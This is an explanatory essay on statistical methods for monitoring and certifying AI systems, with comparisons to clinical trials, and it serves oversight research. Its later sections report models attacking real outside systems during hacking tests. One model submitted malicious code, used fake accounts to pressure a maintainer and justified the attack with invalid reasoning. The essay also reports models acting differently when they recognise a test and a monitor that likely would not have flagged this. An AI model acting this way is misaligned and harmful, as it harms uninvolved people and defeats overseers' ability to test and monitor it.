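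Any such monitor responds slowly after a long period of good performance. If the refund agent fails on 1% of its first 10,000 runs, the bettor's wealth will typically shrink to less than a trillionth of a dollar. If the failure rate then doubles to 2%, the wealth will take about 8,800 more runs to reach $20, compared with about 830 if the rate had been 2% from the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method has a related weakness when the data drift, because it then tracks the average error rate since release. If a model made errors on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and on 30% after that, the average would take another 3,300 cases to rise from 10% to 15%.

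One remedy is to start a new bet at every run and raise the alarm when any bet reaches the threshold. Because the new bets never end, the company can't keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, but it can limit how often false alarms occur. With a threshold of 100,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100,000 runs, and the company would detect a doubling of the failure rate after about 3,000 runs, however long the agent had worked well. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to deployed models and shows that more harmful changes have shorter expected detection delays.

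All these methods depend on identifying which outputs were wrong, which often requires an expert. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses this with prediction-powered inference, which supplements a few verified labels with many labels predicted by another model and uses the verified ones to correct the predictions' bias. As before, the goals are to limit false alarms and to detect real harm as quickly as possible.

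### Stopping an agent partway through a task

*E-valuator* (2025) uses the same mathematics to monitor a single task. An AI agent works through the task in steps, and a second model, called a verifier, scores its progress after each one. The null hypothesis is that the agent will finish correctly. The e-process is the probability of the scores so far among tasks that fail, divided by their probability among tasks that succeed. The system can stop the agent once this ratio reaches 1/α.

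Suppose the verifier gives a low score at 60% of the steps in failing tasks and 20% of the steps in successful ones, independently at each step. A low score triples the likelihood ratio, and a high score halves it (0.4/0.8). Three low scores in a row bring it to 27, above the threshold of 20 for an alpha of 5%. Two bring it only to 9, so the system could not prevent damage done in the first two steps.

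The guarantee is that the system will interrupt, on average, at most five of every 100 tasks that would have succeeded. It does not limit how many failing tasks get through. If the verifier gave the same scores to good and bad work, the ratio would stay at 1, so the system would never stop a task but would still meet its error limit. *E-valuator* notes that users can choose to limit missed failures instead.

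The guarantee also assumes that the company knows how often each pattern of scores occurs, but in practice the company must estimate this from earlier tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) discusses using such calibration data to set the threshold, instead of using 1/α. The resulting threshold catches more failures, but an unlucky set of calibration tasks could leave the false alarm rate above its target.

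### Judging a new policy from old logs

When monitoring shows that a policy is doing badly, the company may want to know whether a different one would do better before any user meets it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the logged actions of the old policy. The basic method, importance sampling, extends the weighting that corrects estimates from bandit trials. Each logged case has a weight of

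(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

Suppose a customer service assistant passes a random 10% of conversations to human staff and answers the rest itself. Staff resolve 90% of their conversations and the assistant resolves 70% of its own, so the company resolves 72% overall. A proposed policy would pass a random half to staff. To estimate its resolution rate from 1,000 logged conversations, the company counts each of the 100 that went to staff 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each of the other 900 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times. Staff resolved 90 of these conversations and the assistant 630, so the estimate is (90 × 5 + 630 × 0.56)/1,000, or 80%, which is correct even though the company has never used the new policy.

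Most of the evidence for the estimate comes from 100 conversations, so its standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if 1,000 people had used the new policy. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement to guard against this uncertainty. The developer uses part of the log to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on its performance. The new policy replaces the old one only if this bound is better than the old policy's performance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a way to improve on the current policy in safety-critical uses, with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

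Whether the company approves the new policy depends on which lower bound it uses. If the 1,000 conversations were the test portion, a 95% lower bound based on the normal approximation would be about 73%, just enough to approve the policy. A simple bound that avoids this approximation and uses only the largest possible weight would be about 61%, and the company would need almost 6,000 conversations to approve the same policy. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) offers a tighter bound, which divides the weights by their total.

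No bound can do much when the logged probabilities are tiny. Suppose the old assistant had passed on only one conversation in 1,000. Each of those conversations would now count 500 times. A log of 1,000 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate would then be about 35%. With one successful handover the estimate would be about 85%, and with two it would be 135%, which is impossible. A careful bound would not support approving the policy, which is safe but useless.

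A careless bound can hide serious harm. Suppose the company estimates the rate of harmful outcomes in the same way, and handovers cause harm 10% of the time. The new policy would harm about 5% of users, but the log has a 90% chance of containing no harm from a handover. In that case, every logged value would be zero, so the estimated rate and its estimated standard error would both be zero. If the old policy had never handed over a conversation, the company could not estimate the harm from handovers by reweighting the log.

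Long sequences of decisions make small probabilities unavoidable, because the weights multiply. A customer whose ten conversations all went to staff would count almost ten million (5¹⁰) times. A language model's reply is also a sequence, made up of several hundred word fragments. If a new version were 5% more likely to choose each of 300 fragments, that reply would count more than two million times. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) avoids multiplying the weights by estimating how often the new policy would reach each situation. Another approach weights only the prediction errors of a learned model, as Hadad and colleagues do for adaptive experiments. In a simulated driving task, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found larger gains with this approach than with importance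 sampling, which could not be used to accept a policy very different from the old one. These methods help most when the log contains some cases like those the new policy would produce.

Missing probabilities are a different problem, because the developer can often estimate them. Using estimates can even improve accuracy. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 conversations went to staff by chance instead of 100. Weights based on the true 10% would give an estimate of 88%, while weights based on the observed 12% would bring it back to 80%. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimated probabilities often give more accurate results than the true ones because they correct for this kind of chance variation.

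But the log must record everything that influenced both the old policy's choice and the outcome. Suppose most of the questions the assistant passed to staff were about billing, which staff resolve easily, and the log didn't record the topic. The estimate would then be calculated as if staff did equally well on every topic. The lower bound would be off by the same amount, and a larger log would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. Missing probabilities can lead even a careful developer to approve a bad policy, whereas tiny ones mostly lead a careful developer to reject good policies. The easiest protection is to record the probability of every action when the policy takes it, and to keep some randomness in the choice where that is safe.

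### False alarms and missed harms

A 5% limit on false alarms means that a good policy will probably run undisturbed, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing a bad one. Even an alarm that never sounds would meet it. Suppose the true failure rate in the refund example is 1.2%, so the null hypothesis is false. With a bet on 2%, the bettor's wealth typically grows in the long run only when the rate is above about 1.44%. At 1.2% it tends to shrink, and the chance that the alarm ever sounds is only about 19%, even if the company watches forever.

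The bettor can put half the dollar on a rate of 2% and half on 1.2%. The combined wealth is still an e-process, and a true rate of 1.2% will eventually trigger the alarm, but this takes about 20,000 runs on average, compared with about 1,000 for a rate of 2%. A weak harm can therefore do more damage before detection than a severe one, in this case about 40 failures beyond the tolerated rate compared with about 10.

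Underreporting is harder to fix. If users report only half of the agent's failures, a true failure rate of 2% appears as 1% in the data. The data then satisfy the null hypothesis even though the true rate violates it, so the alarm has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding.

To limit missed harms, the company has to reverse the burden of proof and bet against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 2% or more. Sokolova and Sokolov use such a reversed bet to detect futility in trials. In simulations where the true benefit was 3 percentage points and the smallest worthwhile benefit was 10, the reversed bet detected futility in 54% of trials. A confidence sequence detected it in 14%, but with a stricter error limit (5% rather than 10%).

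For the refund agent, the reversed bettor's wealth is 1 divided by the original bettor's. After 10 failures in 1,000 runs, the original bettor has $0.04 and the reversed bettor has about $23, which exceeds the $20 needed to reject a failure rate of 2% or more at the 5% level. The company could require this result before giving the agent more work. With between 11 and 18 failures, neither bettor would have $20 at that point, and the company would have to decide whether to keep the agent running until it is proven harmful or stop it until it is proven safe.

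## Where the comparison between trials and AI deployment fails

Whichever side has to prove its case about the refund agent, the calculation assumes that somebody recognizes each failure and that future refunds resemble past ones. Clinical trials have procedures that make assumptions like these reasonable. The argument for certifying an adaptive AI system in the same way has five premises:

1. The developer can state in advance what counts as an error.
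2. The cases in the test represent the cases the system will meet in use.
3. Outcomes become known promptly, and the cases are independent of one another.
4. The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
5. An independent party holds the data.

If all five hold, a limit on the test's error rate also limits the chance of releasing a harmful system. Trials don't satisfy them perfectly, and each is harder to satisfy with AI systems.

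### Stating the error in advance

A trial protocol names a main outcome, such as death or tumor response, and defines it precisely enough that doctors who don't know a patient's treatment can decide whether it occurred. Investigators also record unexpected side effects, but the 2.5% limit doesn't cover these, and regulators have to judge them case by case. So even in medicine, the premise holds better for benefits than for harms.

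A general-purpose AI model that can write code and use the internet can do many harmful things that nobody listed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on hacking exercises that required it to retrieve protected data (a "flag") from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI has found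 no resulting harm. A score that counted only retrieved flags would not have recorded any of these actions.

A danger can be hard to recognize even when a developer has named it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the company's evidence, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Nobody can calculate how often a test would miss this event if experts with this much access can't be sure whether it occurred.

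Developers can build a test for an unexpected kind of error, but only after it has happened once. After the incident, AISI created 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often various models attacked someone outside the exercise. A developer could instead define an error broadly, as any action the user did not authorize, and ask people to judge a random sample of cases. The judges' mistakes would then limit how rare an error the test can detect. If they wrongly flag one case in 1,000 and the true error rate is one in 100,000, there will be a hundred false reports for every real error.

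### Whether the test resembles use

Randomization makes a trial's comparison fair for the patients who take part, and the drug's approved uses limit it mostly to similar patients. AI testing has weaker protections because users change over time, developers reuse test cases, and simulators may be wrong about situations that no earlier system produced.

Testers may also deliberately choose conditions that differ from ordinary use. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, and said these conditions did not reflect commercial use. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for nine of 43 runs extends from about 11% to 35%. This interval accounts for chance variation under the test conditions but does not estimate the rate under other conditions.

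The comparison also fails on timing, because patients can't buy a new drug before its trials, but an AI company may use a new model for its own work long before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

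A small gap in test coverage can matter more than all the measured error. Suppose a test shows that a system fails at most 1% of the time in conditions that make up 95% of its use, and nobody has tested the other 5%. The overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%, and a larger test of the familiar conditions would hardly change this. The developer could draw test cases at random from real use, or restrict the system to the tested conditions. Restricting a general-purpose model is harder, since people buy it for the range of tasks it can do.

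### How many clean runs a rare harm requires

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of runs, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without harm, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with that confidence that a version causes harm in fewer than one run in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 runs without harm. At the one-sided 2.5% significance level of a typical drug trial, it needs about 370,000.

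A plan that tolerates no harmful runs will also reject many acceptable versions. The company can allow a few harmful runs if it pays for a larger test:

| Harmful runs allowed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
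| 5 | 1,051,000 | 57% | 99.9% |

A popular assistant can complete 300,000 conversations quickly, but someone has to establish that none of them did harm. Reading them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. If the company relies on conversations with real users, a version whose harm rate is exactly at the limit will harm three users on average over the 300,000 conversations.

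Most drug trials are also too small to detect such rare harms, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The drug stays the same, so each new patient adds to the evidence. When a developer replaces an AI model, the count of clean runs starts again unless there is good reason to think the new version is as safe as the old one. An error budget increases the number of clean runs needed. Under the 1/i² series with a total alpha of 5%, the tenth version would need about 810,000.

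Driverless cars have some of the longest records of any AI system. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million miles driven through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported that November. Injury crashes are common enough to make this strong evidence about injuries. For deaths, however, the entire record is only about as long as Kalra and Paddock's minimum, which assumes that nobody died.

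A record pooled over many software versions describes their average, and the next version may differ from it. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. An 82% reduction would leave 0.72. Ten versions with equal mileage could produce this average if each had a rate of 0.72, or if nine had a rate of 0.6 and the latest had 1.8. The latest version would still be safer than the human drivers, but would have three times the injury crash rate of the earlier versions. Over its first 5 million miles, it would be expected to have nine crashes instead of three. An alarm triggered by the seventh crash would catch the problem 79% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm for a version as safe as the earlier nine.

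Separate figures for each version would be more informative about the next one. If the next version comes from the same process as the previous 20, the chance that it is the worst of the 21 is one in 21, or about 5%. That doesn't limit how much worse it could be, and the 5% figure wouldn't hold after a major redesign, because the new version would come from a different process.

### Late outcomes and shared causes

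A trial follows each patient for a fixed period, and one patient's recovery seldom affects another's. When it might, as with an infectious disease, investigators can randomize whole towns and analyze each town as a single unit.

AI failures can stay hidden for longer than a version remains in use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August because the scan had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.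 That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, so they are closer to one failure with four consequences than to four independent failures. A released model's failures are not independent either, because every copy has the same weaknesses, and one unusual kind of request can make thousands of copies fail on the same day.

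Repeated scenarios reduce the information in a test, just as returning users do in a staged rollout. Suppose a developer runs each of 100 scenarios 3,000 times and sees no harm in any of the 300,000 runs. If each scenario triggers the harm either every time or never, the developer has only 100 independent observations. By the rule of three, up to 3% of scenarios could still be dangerous. The developer would learn much more from running 300,000 different scenarios once each, though writing that many is harder.

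Developers can also use the fixed follow-up period from trials. They could wait a set time after each stage of a release and check a random sample of old transcripts to estimate how many failures their usual searches miss. But a harm like the one from January would take longer to appear than many models stay in use, given how quickly users in Cawley's data moved to new ones.

### Systems that recognize a test

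An AI model can check its instructions and surroundings for signs of a test, and may act differently if it finds them. A drug can't do this, but the patients and doctors in a trial can know they are part of one, so investigators often use placebos and hide who is receiving which treatment, which is called blinding.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full report on AISI's investigation, describes two experiments on this. In one, the researchers took Mythos 5's progress notes from shortly before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, the model would usually say, if asked, that an attack was harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked in every run.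 When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Asking a model what it ought to do would take far less work than running it thousands of times, but here the answers were a poor guide to its behavior.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so the file wasn't evidence either way. In all the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found, the conclusion let the model continue. They believe this reflects a bias towards completing the task, though they had no access to the training data that might confirm it.

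The other experiment used the 100 simulated challenges and eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
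| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness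 of the test explains the improvement.

Suspicion can also make a test exaggerate the danger. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may attack because it expects to hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The rule of three shows how much evidence can be lost when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of them. Only 30,000 of 300,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on the rate of harm rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If it recognizes 99%, the limit is one in 1,000. If it recognizes all of them, the test provides no evidence about real use, however many runs it includes. The developer can't simply look up the percentage, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

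Trial investigators sometimes check their blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. AISI similarly asked the models what the exercise was for, and Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. To interpret that figure, a developer would need to ask the same question after real tasks, because some models say they are in a simulation even when they are not. If the model's answers were the same in both settings, it probably couldn't tell tests from real tasks.

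A developer could also measure behavior in real use, where the model has no test to recognize. But this exposes people to any harm that a monitor can't block in time, and the model's biased reasoning can mislead the monitor too. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

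### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, AI companies had nothing like a trial's monitoring committee. They hold all their own data, and most outside testers saw only a nearly finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise that month.

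Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions. OpenAI has admitted four organizations on narrower terms, as it announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the conditions for another nonprofit's six-week visit and states that its access is not "employee-like".

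| | Trial monitoring committee | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Interim results for each arm | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Independence | Outside experts with no conflict of interest | A nonprofit, some of whose staff have social ties to AI companies | A nonprofit that takes no payment for the pilot; OpenAI approves the staff |
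| Reporting | A recommendation to the sponsor, and records that the regulator later reads | Public reports, with redactions | A public report, with redactions and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Power to stop | Recommends stopping | None announced | None; it can take disputes to a board committee |

A trial's monitoring committee keeps information from a sponsor who might misuse it, whereas an evaluator embedded in an AI company tries to learn what the company already knows. Even with embedded evaluators, the company can watch every test, change the model and try again.

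A monitoring committee usually can't stop a trial by itself either. Sponsors take its advice seriously because a sponsor that ignores it will have to explain the decision to a regulator who can refuse to approve the drug. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such regulator to back them. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI may be the nonprofit foundation that oversees the company, whose safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that the nonprofit kept full control over decisions such as when to resume training after an incident, but it sees early signs that the nonprofit's oversight is too weak.

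Critics doubt that these arrangements provide a real check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that assessors in OpenAI's program can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

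The early results support both sides. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning as a drug regulator could. But METR was free to disclose this and to state its main conclusions about risk. These terms are better than those of an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block that review, though it made no redactions. Scrutiny has also helped even without the power to stop anything, as when Anthropic found the transcripts of the January incident while collecting material to share with METR.

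Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That may protect users, but the published result could then describe a system that has already changed. Companies can also decide not to take part, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). For AI evaluation to come closer to a trial, an outside body would have to keep the test cases, run the comparison and send the result to someone who could block the release.

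### Phased approval for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want a regulator to have that power. In *Wired* in 2019, Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell called for FDA-style trials of algorithms. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a more detailed scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. *Certified Safe* argues that leading developers build models in similar stages, so a regulator could check all of them at the same points. It also argues that approval would give the regulator information that developers now keep to themselves, and that changes to a model after release seem to require a regulator with the power to approve them.

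In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe several problems with FDA-style approval for AI. A regulator would have to define the product, which is difficult when one company trains a model and others adapt it and build it into their own services. Nobody can yet list all the possible harms or estimate their probabilities. Some harms could also affect people who don't use the product. Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether, and they expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to make it more workable.

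These objections are serious for a statistical certificate, but less so for a regulator that can refuse approval. In 1938 the FDA gained the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market, but Congress did not require well-controlled studies of effectiveness until 1962. An AI regulator could likewise begin by judging the available evidence without a fixed error rate. Its decisions would then depend more on its expertise and be harder for developers to predict.

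### Whether an error rate is the right target

An error rate counts every wrong approval equally, but the people affected care about how much harm each one causes. Suppose an assistant has a million users a day, and a harmful update would hurt one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people a day. One company approves 5% of such updates and takes 30 days to notice and withdraw them. Another approves 20% but withdraws them within a day. For each harmful update proposed, the first company hurts 150 people on average and the second hurts 20, even though only the first meets a 5% limit on wrong approvals.

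Supporters of this approach would rather spend money on fast detection and rollback than on stricter tests. They have a strong case when harms are visible and reversible, but withdrawing a model can't recover stolen data or remove malicious code that other programs have already copied. The approach also requires an estimate of the probability that each update is harmful, whereas limiting type I error does not. If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much damage as a right one does good, approval makes sense only when that probability is below about 0.1%, and few estimates are that precise.

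When failures are too rare to count, engineers often argue instead from a system's structure that several barriers would have to fail together. Suppose a developer shows that an AI agent attempts a dangerous action in fewer than one run in 1,000, and that a separate barrier lets through fewer than one attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs in fewer than one run in a million. Supporting this conclusion with 95% confidence would take about 3,700 clean tests each of the agent and the barrier, compared with 3 million clean runs of the whole system.

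After its incident, UK AISI similarly concluded that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing outside assessment on a developer's safety claims, each of which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. These claims can cover matters that no trial measures, such as whether a company monitors every place where it uses a model.

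The calculation fails if one mistake can disable several barriers at once, or if a capable agent looks for the weakest one. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they had no internet access, the network was supposed to enforce this, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test. One configuration mistake was therefore enough to let the models reach real systems. The developer also relies on judgment in treating the barriers as independent, and the resulting error may be far larger than any sampling error. An evaluator can partly test this independence by disabling one barrier and checking whether the others still hold.
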